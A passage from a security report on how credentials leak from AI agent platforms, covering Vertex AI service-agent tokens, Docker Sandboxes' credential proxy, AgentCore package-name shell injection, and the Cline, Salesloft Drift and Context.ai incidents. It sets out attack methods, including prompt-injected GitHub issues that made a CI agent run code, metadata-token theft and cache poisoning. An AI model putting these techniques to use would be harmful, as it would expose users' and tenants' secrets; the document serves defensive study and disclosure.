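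Suppose each client's chatbot has 500 conversations a day and 2% of users would type their password when asked (both figures are invented). An attacker limited to one client would collect 10 passwords a day, while one with access to the shared environment would collect 120. If N, the number of exposed credentials, were counted before the attack, it would not include these passwords, because users would not yet have typed them into the chatbot.

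Google's permission system also treats the project as a boundary. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* explains that access granted at the project level covers every resource in the project, while a Google service needs an additional role to read storage in a different project. Google Cloud's *Playbook tools* adds that Dialogflow can call Cloud Run services in its own project without further permission. In the agency's project, one client's chatbot could therefore call a service built for another client, unless the service made its own checks. Giving each client a separate project would avoid these problems, and would have confined Rogue Agent to a single client.

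### The default identity on Vertex AI

The identity that Varonis reached through the metadata service could do very little, but the equivalent identity on Vertex AI had much broader access. *Double Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, examines Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that runs customers' agents. The Hacker News (2026) covered the research in March.

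By default, the agents ran as a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages so that one of its services can act inside a customer's project. Despite the name, it is not an AI agent. The researchers deployed an AI agent with a tool that requested the service agent's token from the metadata service and returned it in the reply. Having stolen the token, they used it themselves instead of acting only through the AI agent.

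| What the researchers tried to reach | Whose it was | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All storage buckets in the customer's project | The customer's | Full read access |
| Private repositories of container images for Vertex AI | Google's | Listed the contents and downloaded images |
| Storage in the Google-managed project that hosted the agent | Google's | Read deployment files, some with details of internal systems |
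| A restricted bucket named in one of those files | Google's | Access denied |

The first row matters most to customers. An agent that needed a single folder could read every file in the project's storage, which might include customer records, backups or configuration files containing more credentials. The service agent belonged to the whole project rather than to any one AI agent, so in the agency example, a malicious agent built for one client could have read the files of all 12.

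The second and third rows describe access that crosses the boundary between a customer and Google. Unit 42 confirmed that an ordinary user account could not open the private repositories, so the researchers' access came from the service agent. The images contain the core software of the system that runs agents, which someone could study to look for further flaws.

An attacker who could replace those images might be able to run code in other customers' agents. When Unit 42 asked about this, Google said that controls nobody can override prevent the service agent from changing production images. Unit 42 accepts this assurance but doesn't report testing it. The study therefore demonstrates access to Google's restricted material but not to other customers' agents or data.

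The token's OAuth scopes, which list the services it may be used with, also included Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive. The agent still could not access anyone's mail, because it would also have needed permissions that Google doesn't grant by default. Unit 42 objects to the scopes because customers could not remove them. If an administrator later granted the missing permissions, anyone with a stolen token could immediately access those services.

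Unit 42's agent was malicious from the start, as a pre-built agent from an untrustworthy source might be. An attacker could also alter an existing agent. In *Double Agent*, a report from the security company XM Cyber, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) added hidden code to an agent's currency conversion tool and obtained a token for the same service agent. They needed permission to update the agent but no access to the project's storage, because Vertex AI would accept the new code from a public bucket in any account. The token also let them read users' chats and the agent's stored memories. Prompt injection alone would probably have exposed the token only if the agent already had a tool that could run code or send requests to the metadata service.

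Shparaga and Hasson found another route in Ray on Vertex AI, which spreads computing jobs over several machines. A person with the Viewer role, meant for read-only access, could open a command line with full rights on the main machine. From there, they could get the token of another default service agent and use it to read and change data in storage and in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Unit 42 had earlier found that the same service agent could delete all of a project's storage buckets.

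### What Google changed and what it left to customers

Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended", but it forwarded their report to the product team. After Unit 42's report, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and what they do. It also changed how its development kit deploys agents, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work.

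Kovacs says in the trade publication SecurityWeek that Google "addressed the issue" by revising the documentation. Google Cloud's *使用 IAM 进行 Vertex AI 访问权限控制*, a Chinese edition of its access guide, warns that a default identity may be able to read all the Cloud Storage and BigQuery data in a project. A customer who reads this can make a better choice, but the warning doesn't reduce the identity's access.

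Google recommends that customers replace the default service agent with their own account that has only the permissions their AI agent needs, much as AWS tells customers to limit an agent's execution role. This greatly limits what a thief could do with the token. However, agents keep the broad default unless customers know about the problem and make the change themselves.

Google now also offers the option of giving each agent its own identity. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* explains that the agent can initially access only a few resources, such as a model and its own logs, sessions and memories. Its tokens are also tied to a certificate in the environment where it runs, so a copied token doesn't work elsewhere. This should prevent the kind of theft that Unit 42 demonstrated. An attacker could still misuse the agent's permissions through the agent itself, so those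 permissions still need to be narrow.

The customer has to select this option when creating the agent. Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents* shows that agents set up with service accounts still run as the default service agent unless the customer supplies another account. Google suggests granting common permissions, such as logging, to all of a project's agents at once and granting access to sensitive data individually. A customer who grants data access to the whole group loses some of the benefit of separate identities, because every agent can again read data that only one of them needs.

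### Vertex AI flaws that crossed between customers

Two other Vertex AI flaws, both involving machine-learning models rather than agents, did let an attacker in one customer's project run code in another's systems. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-2473 Detail* describes one in Vertex AI Experiments, which Google patched in February 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* demonstrates the other, in the software kit that developers use to upload models.

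Both flaws came from predictable names. Every storage bucket on Google Cloud must have a unique name, and the upload software built its default name from the customer's project ID and region. The software checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it. An attacker who knew the project ID could create the bucket first, and the victim's software would then upload the model to the attacker's bucket.

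The attacker then had to replace the model with a malicious file before Vertex AI read it, about 2.5 seconds after the upload. Unit 42's automated program did so in 1.4 seconds. When the victim deployed the model, the file ran code that took a token from the metadata service and sent it to the researchers. The token let them read other models in the same Google-managed project and list the datasets and tables in the victim's own project.

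The attacker needed no access to the victim's project, but the attack worked only if the default bucket didn't exist yet and the victim hadn't chosen a different one. Unit 42 reported the flaw on 5 March 2026. Google added a random string to the bucket name on 31 March and an ownership check on 15 April. Unlike the Dialogflow fix, these changes protect only customers who update the software, which may be running in notebooks and automated training jobs as well as in production.

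## Docker and AWS, 2026: credentials leaving sandboxes that were not broken

Google's hosted agents could read a token because Google put it in the environment where they ran. Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents on a developer's own computer, normally keeps real credentials outside that environment. But until a fix on 30 November 2026, an add-on's publisher could release an update that made Docker send a developer's keys to a new server. On Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a software package's name could be run as a command that read cloud credentials. Neither flaw involved breaking the microVM around the agent. Researchers at security companies demonstrated both flaws, and neither demonstration crossed from one customer to another.

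### How Docker's proxy supplies a key

An agent such as Claude Code needs an API key for the company that runs its model, and often credentials for other services such as GitHub. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, these normally stay in the host computer's credential store, and the code in the microVM receives only a placeholder. A proxy on the host intercepts each outgoing request. If the request is going to a service that should receive a credential, the proxy looks up the credential's value and the header it belongs in (a labelled field at the start of a web request), writes the real key there, and forwards the request.

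Most of these requests are encrypted, so a proxy has to decrypt them before it can add anything. It usually does this by presenting its own certificate in place of the destination's, which works because the sandbox is set up to trust it. Cloudflare (2026), whose hosted sandboxes work this way, creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox and keeps the private key outside the sandbox. If many tenants' sandboxes trusted the same authority, someone who stole its private key might be able to impersonate websites to all of them.

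Docker's proxy gets the destination for each key from a kit, a package that sets up an agent along with its tools, network rules and credentials. Docker ships some kits and third parties write others, so a third-party kit is a kind of skill. This is convenient because the kit's author knows which servers the tools call, and the developer only has to supply the key. But it also lets the author choose where the developer's key is sent. Docker's *Credentials*, which describes the design as of May 2026, doesn't mention the developer approving that choice. By August, Docker required that approval for third-party kits.

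### The approval and the update

The first time a third-party kit requests a credential, Docker prompts the developer to approve the domains that would receive it. If the developer agrees, Docker saves those domains in a file under the service's name. For example, a developer might approve Anthropic's own domain for an Anthropic key.

Peyton Kennedy of Endor Labs, an application-security company, found that Docker did not enforce the saved domains on later runs. Docker checked only whether the developer had approved the service, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. So a kit's author, or anyone who had taken over their account, could publish an update that still requested the Anthropic key but named a different server as its destination. Once a developer had the update, the proxy would send the real key to that server without prompting them.

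Network rules offered little protection, because a kit also lists the servers its sandbox may contact. Docker's examples put both lists in the same file, so one update could change both.

The log didn't reveal the theft either. It recorded that Docker had allowed the connection but not that the proxy had added a key, so the entry would have looked ordinary to an administrator. A developer looking for past misuse could compare the servers in the log with the domains they had approved, but this would only narrow the search, because agents contact many servers without using a credential.

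The flaw first appeared in version 0.43.0 and affected 13 built-in services that shared code: Anthropic, Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Droid, GitHub, Google, Groq, Mistral, Nebius, OpenAI, OpenRouter and xAI. The trade publication PCQuest reports that the demonstration used a test Anthropic credential and that the findings do not confirm widespread exploitation. A thief could have run up charges on a victim's AI account or, with a sufficiently privileged GitHub token, read private code. Docker makes a stored key available to all of a developer's sandboxes unless the developer limits it to one, so a kit installed for a small experiment could have received the same key the developer used for all their other work.

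Version 0.55.0 makes the proxy follow the approved domains. It keeps separate lists for API keys and OAuth tokens, so approving a server for one doesn't approve it for the other, and it treats an approval that lists no domains as missing. Developers who may have run a malicious update also need to replace their keys, and PCQuest recommends checking bills and repository activity.

### What an approval should cover

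Li and colleagues had warned that users approve skills by name, so an update inherits the approval. Docker's design was better because it recorded exactly which destinations the developer had accepted, but the software didn't apply the record.

Docker now asks developers for approval only when a kit requests additional domains, so they see fewer prompts and have more reason to read each one. Requiring approval for every new version of a kit would catch every change, but people who often see the same prompt tend to approve it without reading it.

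This approach doesn't catch updates that misuse an approved destination. For example, a kit with approved access to GitHub could start copying private code to a public page. Docker's built-in list of GitHub addresses includes the site where people publish snippets of text.

Old approvals are especially easy to forget when agents run unattended. Docker tells developers to approve a kit's credentials in advance if the kit will run where nobody can answer a question, such as in an automated testing system. The approval may stay in force through many updates without anyone reviewing it.

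### From one developer's keys to many tenants' keys

Kennedy's flaw exposed the keys of the developer who ran the kit. No other customer was on that developer's computer, so this was not a cross-tenant failure. The flaw matters to shared runtimes because many use the same kind of proxy.

Docker now runs agents for customers. Help Net Security's *Docker introduces OCI-based Kits to package agents and their guardrails* (2026) reports that Docker Cloud Sandboxes use the same trust model and kits as the local version. In September, Docker (2026) also released an experimental agent platform with a searchable catalogue of kits that users can launch from the page. But credentials for cloud sandboxes need a separate setup, and neither IT之家 nor PCQuest says that the flaw affected them.

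Other hosts have similar proxies. Vercel's firewall attaches secrets to requests as they leave the sandbox (Tuttle, 2026, *Full Sandbox egress firewall now available on Hobby plan*). E2B does much the same, but it uses one rule to add a secret to requests for a server and requires a separate rule to let the sandbox contact that server. If the customer controls the second rule and a skill's author can change only the first, a malicious update to the skill would not be enough to send the secret away.

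A proxy that serves many tenants has to determine whose credential to use and where it may be sent. Docker's local proxy, which serves one person, got the destination wrong. LangSmith's server sent requests to the right service but used the wrong person's connection. On a shared platform, either mistake could affect every tenant, however well their sandboxes are separated.

Suppose 200 tenants on a platform install the same skill, and each lets it use two credentials (invented figures). If the platform's proxy had Docker's flaw, one update to the skill could send up to 400 credentials to an attacker.

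### Other ways a proxy can give something away

When a user signs in to a service through OAuth, the service returns new tokens, which Docker's proxy should also hide from the sandbox. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes*, a list of published vulnerabilities, describes an October 2026 flaw in this step. The code that decided whether to hide the tokens treated capital and small letters in a server's name as different, although DNS does not. Code in the sandbox could change the capitalization of the name, reach the real service and receive the tokens unmasked.

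Another October flaw exposed data but not keys. If code in the sandbox supplied its own credential, the proxy could forward it along with the one the proxy had added. Some services might then accept the supplied credential and process the request in an attacker's account, where the attacker could read the request's contents.

Services sometimes repeat a credential in a reply, for example in an error message that quotes the original request. Docker's proxy searches replies for secrets that developers define themselves and masks any it recognises. Docker acknowledges that this can miss some secrets, such as one that a service splits across several fields.

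Docker has also changed the proxy to insert these secrets only in specified headers. In May, the proxy replaced the placeholder anywhere in a request, including the body. Code in the sandbox could presumably have put the placeholder in a document, had the service save the document with the real secret in it, and then read it back.

SSH keys, which developers use to log in to servers and code repositories, don't pass through this proxy. They stay on the host, and code in the sandbox can have the host sign login requests with them. The Japanese technology site @IT, reporting on a Docker blog post, notes that the code can use a key while the sandbox runs but can't copy it out. Network rules have to limit which servers the code can reach with the key.

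### The skills that Docker's sandboxes share

Each Docker sandbox keeps its own software packages and container images. Docker names one exception, a store of skills on the developer's computer that sandboxes share by default. Because of this store, developers don't have to install the same skills in every new sandbox, and the store remains when they delete a sandbox.

In September 2026, Docker's *Share agent skills* said that new sandboxes for supported agents could write to this store by default. It warned that one sandbox could change a skill and another could later load the changed instructions or run the changed scripts. Docker described all sandboxes using the store as within the same trust boundary.

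Suppose a developer tests unfamiliar code in a sandbox without a GitHub credential and does real work in another sandbox that has one. Code in the first sandbox could have rewritten a shared skill, and the agent in the second could then have followed it while using GitHub. Limiting the credential to the second sandbox would not have prevented this. But a changed skill doesn't run on the host by itself, so the immediate danger was to the other sandboxes.

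By November, Docker had made the store read-only by default. Upgrading doesn't change existing sandboxes, so developers have to delete and recreate them to get the new default. Developers can still let a sandbox write to the store, and its changes would then reach the read-only sandboxes too. Docker says edits to an existing skill take effect in running sandboxes immediately. To keep a sandbox separate, a developer has to turn the store off for it.

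All these sandboxes belong to one developer. If a hosted platform let different tenants write to a store like this, the store would connect them much as the package service connected ChatGPT accounts. An attacker would have an easier task than in the ChatGPT case, because agents load skills from a store as part of their normal work. In the ChatGPT case, planted text had to persuade the victim's agent to look for commands.

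### AgentCore: a package name that became a command

On AgentCore, the role's temporary credentials are available inside the microVM, so an attacker only needs to run a command to get them and doesn't have to trick a proxy. Researchers at BeyondTrust, a security vendor, found a way to run one through Code Interpreter, a tool that gives an agent a sandbox for running code.

AWS's Python development kit for AgentCore includes a helper that installs packages in this sandbox. The helper put the package name into an installation command and passed it to a shell, a program that runs text as commands. Some characters tell a shell to end one command and start another, so a crafted package name could add its own command.

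The helper checked names against a list of forbidden characters, but AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) explains that the list was incomplete. Infosecurity Magazine reports that BeyondTrust used this gap to run a command and read the sandbox role's credentials. The flaw affected versions 1.1.3 to 1.6.0. In version 1.6.1, AWS replaced the list with a stricter rule for package names.

BeyondTrust got past that rule too. Python's package installer lets users request extra features by adding an optional part to a package's name. The new rule had to accept this part, but it didn't reject shell commands hidden there. The first fix had changed how the helper checked names but still let a shell interpret them, so any command the check missed could run. Passing the name to the installer as plain data, without a shell, would remove this particular danger.

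AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) covers the second flaw, which affected every version before 1.18.1, so customers who had installed only the first fix were still vulnerable.

An attacker could obtain AWS credentials only if three conditions held.

1. Text that the attacker could influence reached the package helper.
2. The customer used a vulnerable version of the development kit.
3. The customer had created a custom Code Interpreter and attached a role to it.

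A user might have typed the text as a package name, or an agent might have taken it from a web page or a list of required packages in someone else's code repository. If the customer served many clients through one role, the stolen credentials might give access to all of those clients' data.

The Code Interpreter flaw matters more in an application that lets outsiders choose packages but not run code than in one where the agent runs whatever the model writes. In the latter, prompt injection alone might be enough to make the agent read the credentials.

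Untrusted package names would be unsafe even with a perfect check, because anyone can publish a package, and installing one can run its author's code. AWS tells customers to upgrade and to avoid giving the helper untrusted or model-generated names. BeyondTrust recommends attaching no role when the code doesn't need AWS, and monitoring what Code Interpreter does. The company notes that an attacker's activity could look like the application's own in AWS logs, so detection may be difficult.

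### What isolation does for credentials

If a sandbox's isolation holds, code inside it can't directly read credentials stored outside. But isolation doesn't protect credentials the provider puts inside the sandbox or control which requests a proxy adds credentials to.

Daytona, which hosts sandboxes, passed the customer's API credential to a process inside the sandbox, according to its *Security Advisory* (2026). The default setup also let any user take full control of the sandbox without a password, so anyone with command-line access could read the credential from memory and impersonate the account that had launched the sandbox. Daytona says it fixed the problem on 9 April, the day a researcher reported it. If a company ran its own customers' code under one Daytona account, one of those customers might have obtained the credential for the account that ran all the sandboxes.

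Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* observes that a program with unrestricted internet access does not have to escape its microVM to send out anything it can read. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that researchers got data past Vercel Sandbox's network filter through an approved server. According to Smalley, Vercel told the researchers it needed time to find a fix, and did not immediately comment for the article.

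Isolation can fail as well. The Hacker News describes a flaw, since fixed, in how Cloudflare set up shared disks on servers that ran many accounts' containers. Such failures also threaten credential proxies, which protect a key only while the code can't reach the place where it is stored. In September 2026, stack.watch listed a critical flaw in Docker Sandboxes on Macs that let malicious code read and change files on the host and possibly run programs. On Linux machines without a credential store, Docker keeps the real keys in a file on the host, and any program that can read the file can take them.

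## Cline, Salesloft Drift and Context.ai: attacks that were carried out

Security researchers demonstrated the flaws in Docker Sandboxes and AgentCore. In three other incidents, attackers stole and used credentials from companies that make or use AI tools. In August 2025, attackers used tokens held by Drift, a chat product, to export data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. In February 2026, someone used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, a coding agent. In April 2026, the hosting company Vercel disclosed that an attacker had obtained secrets belonging to its customers, starting from an employee's account with an AI tool.

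Prompt injection probably played a part in the Cline attack, but nobody has reported it in the Salesloft Drift or Context.ai attacks. Nobody has reported a sandbox escape in any of the three.

### Cline's issue-sorting agent and its release pipeline

Developers install Cline as a code editor extension or as a command-line program, which is distributed through the npm registry. An automated release pipeline builds and uploads each new version. The pipeline holds publishing tokens, which each registry accepts as proof that an upload comes from Cline. Anyone who gets one of these tokens can send code to Cline's users without breaking into their systems.

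Cline's pipeline ran on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, called workflows. On 21 December 2025, Cline added a workflow in which Claude read and responded to new issues (bug reports and requests posted on GitHub). *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident, explains that anyone with a GitHub account could start this workflow by opening an issue, and that Claude could run shell commands while handling it. The issue's title went directly into Claude's prompt, so an attacker could put instructions in the title.

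The only valuable secret this workflow could access directly was an Anthropic API key. It could not change Cline's source code and did not hold the publishing tokens. But GitHub lets workflows save files in a cache so that later runs don't have to download them again, and the issue workflow shared its cache with the workflow that published a test version of Cline every night. Willison (2026) points out that both stored their software libraries under the same name. The nightly workflow could therefore load libraries left by the issue workflow and run them in the job that held the publishing tokens.

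GitHub doesn't let a workflow overwrite an existing cache entry, but it deletes the least recently used entries once a repository's cache grows beyond 10 GB. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine libraries, then save altered ones under the same name. GitHub used to delete entries only once every 24 hours. In November 2025, a month before Cline added its issue workflow, GitHub began deleting them immediately, so an attacker could do everything in a single run.

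The tokens for the nightly test versions also worked for normal releases. The two registries that carry Cline's VS Code extension issue tokens per publisher rather than per extension. npm can restrict a token to one package, but Cline published its nightly and normal command-line versions as the same package. Cline had recently celebrated five million installs, and many editors update their extensions automatically. N, the number of exposed credentials, is a poor guide to the danger here, because only three publishing tokens, all Cline's, were at risk.

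### What the researcher showed and what the attacker did

In *Clinejection*, security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, 2026) describes finding the flaw and reporting it to Cline on 1 January 2026. He tested it on his own copy of Cline's repository by opening issues with instructions in the title, and Claude ran his code in every attempt. He reports testing only this first stage. He worked out the rest from Cline's public workflow files and his experience in other investigations with a cache-tampering tool he had written.

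Khan emailed Cline and messaged its chief executive, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, 39 days after his first report. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and started to replace its tokens.

Someone else had probably already gained access to the pipeline. Between 31 January and 3 February, several nightly runs failed in a way characteristic of Khan's tool, which is open source. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to have Cline credentials that still worked for npm and for OpenVSX, one of the two extension registries. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every old token.

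Cline had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Its staff checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but Rizwan explains that the page didn't list the exposed token.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, an outsider used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. Apart from the version number, the only change was an extra installation step that installed OpenClaw, the agent served by the ClawHub skill marketplace described earlier. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 a.m., so the unauthorised one was the latest version for about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites the security company StepSecurity's figure of roughly 4,000 downloads and quotes Microsoft as seeing a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Automated systems also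 download packages, often repeatedly, so far fewer than 4,000 people may have received the unauthorised version.

Cline says that no user received malicious code and that nobody took user data. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline found that the rest of the package matched the previous version. But the attacker could have used the same installation step to run any other program with the user's permissions, including one that copied credentials.

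| Stage | Evidence that it happened to Cline |
| --- | --- |
| An issue title made Claude run an attacker's code | None published; Khan reproduced this stage in his own copy |
| The attacker planted altered libraries in the cache | Unusual failures in the nightly runs |
| The release workflow gave up its tokens | The anonymous email, and the later use of the npm token |
| An outsider published a release with the token | Confirmed by Cline |

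Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) treats the whole sequence as established and attributes the release to an actor who exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed. Khan writes only that the actor "presumably" did so, which fits the evidence better. The failed runs make cache tampering likely, but an attacker first had to run code in one of Cline's workflows. Khan calls the issue agent the most obvious way to do that but doesn't claim to have confirmed it. Cline explains how the flaw could have exposed the token but cites no record of the theft.

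Cline has since removed the issue agent and stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials. It also replaced its long-lived npm token with a system in which GitHub confirms the publishing workflow's identity each time it runs, so an attacker would have no token to save and use a week later. Each release now carries a signed record of the source code it came from. Someone who managed to run code inside the publishing workflow might still be able to publish during that run, so removing the caches was just as important.

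### Agents in other release pipelines

Before Khan's disclosure, another security company, Aikido Security, had publicly described the same pattern. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* reports that Aikido found it in the pipelines of at least five Fortune 500 companies and in Google's repository for Gemini CLI, a coding agent. Google fixed that repository within four days.

In 2026, Novee Security, an AI penetration-testing company, tested the pipelines in which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own coding agents. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a GitHub issue could make Anthropic's agent run code and expose GitHub and Anthropic credentials. In Google's pipeline, an attacker could read credentials from the process that had started the agent. In OpenAI's, a file left by one agent could pass instructions to the next, according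 to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, the researcher, Elad Meged, says that prompt injection only delivered the attacks, and that the faults lay in how one stage trusted what another had approved. For example, one stage may approve a command because it only reads data, and a later stage may publish the output. Anthropic patched its pipeline several times, and Meged found a new route after each patch until the last round he describes. These were demonstrations, and all three companies have issued fixes, but Novee found similar settings in more than 100 public repositories.

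### Salesloft Drift: one supplier's store of customers' tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites, owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Customers connected Drift to other systems, such as Slack, Google email and Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. For each OAuth connection, Drift held a token that gave it access to that customer's account.

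The attackers used Salesloft's GitHub account before they reached the chat agent. Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September 2025. Between March and June, the attackers used the GitHub account to download code, add a guest user and set up workflows. Mandiant also found that they had searched for secrets and copied some from environment variables, the named settings that a program reads when it runs. They then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens for customers' connections.

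Salesloft hasn't said whether the intruder used the copied secrets to get into the AWS environment, though that would be an obvious way in. It also hasn't said how the intruder got into GitHub. CyberScoop pointed this out in September 2025, and the final summary still doesn't include an explanation.

The main theft ran from 8 August until at least 18 August. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attackers counted the records in a customer's Salesforce account and then exported large amounts of data. The researchers found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Each request carried a valid token, so Salesforce gave the attackers the access the customer had granted to Drift.

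Drift's own requests came from a known list of addresses, while many of the attackers' requests came from rented servers or from Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses. The attackers deleted their query jobs, but the logs remained, so customers could search them for connections that had used a Drift token from an address not on that list.

The attackers searched the exported data for AWS keys, passwords, and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Support records are likely to contain these because people sometimes paste credentials into requests for help. Larsen and colleagues conclude that the campaign's main purpose was to collect such credentials. The attackers could therefore gain access to systems that a customer had never connected to Drift.

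### How many organisations, and what revocation could stop

In August, Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that the theft might have affected. By early September, only 22 companies had confirmed an impact, according to The Hacker News. The first figure is an estimate of possible victims, while the second includes only companies that investigated and disclosed the result. The true number is probably between the two, and Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) puts it in the hundreds.

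The losses varied widely. Palo Alto Networks says the data taken from its account were mostly business contacts, internal sales records and basic details of support cases. Elastic, a search-software company, found that the attackers had not reached its Salesforce data but that the Drift Email connection had exposed one email account. Elastic had started its search without any notice that it was a victim.

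On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft initially said that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that this was wrong, because on 9 August the attackers had also used Drift Email tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens too and advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

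Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth connections centrally, but not the API keys that some customers had used to connect Drift to other services. Those customers had to revoke the keys at the outside services.

The credentials inside the exported data were even harder to deal with. Suppose the attackers held one token for each of 700 organisations, and each organisation's records contained five working passwords or keys (both figures are invented). Salesloft and its partners could cancel the 700 tokens in a day, but the 3,500 passwords and keys would keep working until each organisation had searched its own records and replaced the ones it found. The formula for N would give 700, because it counts only what the attackers could read at the start.

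Like Smithery, Drift kept many customers' secrets in one place. Short-lived access tokens alone could not limit the damage, because Drift also stored refresh tokens.

### Context.ai and Vercel: from an AI workspace to customers' secrets

In June 2025, Context.ai released AI Office Suite, a consumer product whose AI agents helped people make documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one of its employees signed up with a work account and granted the product "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026).

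Trend Micro, a security vendor, traces the attack to about February 2026, when Lumma Stealer infected Context.ai. This malware copies saved passwords and login tokens from a computer. Context.ai doesn't mention the infection in its statement. It says that in March it found and stopped an intruder in its AWS environment, hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate, and informed one customer. It then closed the environment and withdrew the product.

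Closing the servers did not cancel the tokens the intruder had already copied. Context.ai learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken OAuth tokens belonging to some of its consumer users.

According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to take over the employee's Vercel account. From there, the attacker got into Vercel's internal systems and then reached environment variables that Vercel stored for its customers, which often contain API keys and database passwords. Neither company explains how a token issued to an AI tool led to control of the whole Google account. An OAuth token normally gives access only to certain data, such as mail or files, although "Allow All" would have made that access very broad.

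Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading its value later. The attacker got variables without this mark. Vercel had encrypted these too, but the attacker could decrypt them through Vercel's systems. A database password left on the default setting therefore had less protection than one marked sensitive. Vercel has since announced stronger defaults.

Vercel first said the attack affected a limited subset of customers, then found a small number of additional accounts when it searched its logs more widely. It gives no total. It also found some accounts with signs of compromise that it believes had a separate cause. The Hacker News (2026) reports that someone using the name ShinyHunters claimed responsibility and asked $2 million for the stolen data.

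An attacker inside Vercel might also have tried to publish a malicious version of one of its widely used npm packages, as someone did with Cline's. It could have reached developers who had never stored anything with Vercel. Vercel checked its packages with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket, and found no sign of tampering.

Vercel says that the incident originated at Context.ai, while Context.ai says that Vercel's Google settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad permissions for a company account. Both can be true, since stricter settings at Vercel would have made the stolen token less useful, and better protection at Context.ai might have prevented the theft. Vercel also warns that the wider compromise of the AI tool's Google connection may have affected hundreds of users at many organisations.

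Vercel told customers to replace every secret they hadn't marked as sensitive. Deleting a project would not be enough, because a stolen database password still works after the project is gone. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026, about six months after disclosing it.

### Which of the six steps occurred

| | Cline | Salesloft Drift | Context.ai and Vercel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Entry | Probably a GitHub issue | Salesloft's GitHub account, by unknown means | Context.ai's AWS environment, possibly after a malware infection |
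| 2. Execution | Probably, in Cline's workflows | The intruder set up workflows; their purpose is unknown | No attacker code reported after the malware |
| 3. Crossing the tenant boundary | None | Drift's AWS environment, with many customers' tokens | Context.ai's users' tokens, then Vercel's customers' variables |
| 4. Reaching a credential | npm publishing token | Customers' OAuth tokens | An employee's OAuth token, then customers' secrets |
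| 5. Getting it out | Yes, by an unconfirmed route | Yes | Yes for the token; probably for the secrets |
| 6. Use downstream | Unauthorised release on npm | Export of Salesforce data and access to some email | Takeover of the employee's accounts; no use of customers' secrets reported |
| Prompt injection | Probable, unconfirmed | None reported | None reported |
| Sandbox escape | None reported | None reported | None reported |
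| Shared platform | GitHub Actions, but the shared cache was Cline's own | Drift | Context.ai and Vercel |

Cline is the only one of the three attacks in which an AI agent's behaviour probably helped the attacker, but it wasn't a cross-tenant failure as defined here. The issue agent and the release workflow both belonged to Cline, and nobody has reported that the attacker reached another GitHub customer's jobs. Other people trusted Cline's releases and ran the unauthorised software on their own machines.

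Drift and Context.ai each exposed many customers through one supplier, and Vercel then exposed some of its own customers, which is why Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls the Context.ai case in effect a double supply-chain attack. These attacks crossed tenant boundaries, but the published accounts describe intruders in the suppliers' cloud environments, not a flawed skill or one customer's agent breaking into another's. The AI products mattered because users had given them access to so many other systems, and a conventional product with the same tokens would have been just as useful to the attackers.

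## What the cases share, and which defences would have stopped them

This table covers nine of the demonstrations and the three real attacks. "None reported" means that the published account does not describe the step, though it may have happened.

| Case | How the attacker entered | Shared component | Prompt injection needed? | Sandbox escape? | Theft or borrowed authority | Crossed customers? | Demonstration or attack |
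| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smithery | A build setting in a submitted server | Build machine and its cloud token | No | No | Theft | Yes, to other authors' servers | Demonstration |
| ChatGPT | Text in the victim's conversation | Package service | Yes | No | Borrowed authority | Yes | Demonstration |
| LangSmith Agent Builder | An ordinary account | Worker and tool server | No | No | Borrowed authority | Yes | Demonstration |
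| Writer | A link that a user opened | Unclear | None reported | None reported | Theft | Yes, reportedly | Demonstration |
| Dialogflow CX | Permission to edit one chatbot | Execution environment | No | No | Theft | No, one project only | Demonstration |
| Vertex AI agents | A malicious agent | Default service identity | No | No | Theft | No, but reached Google's own files | Demonstration |
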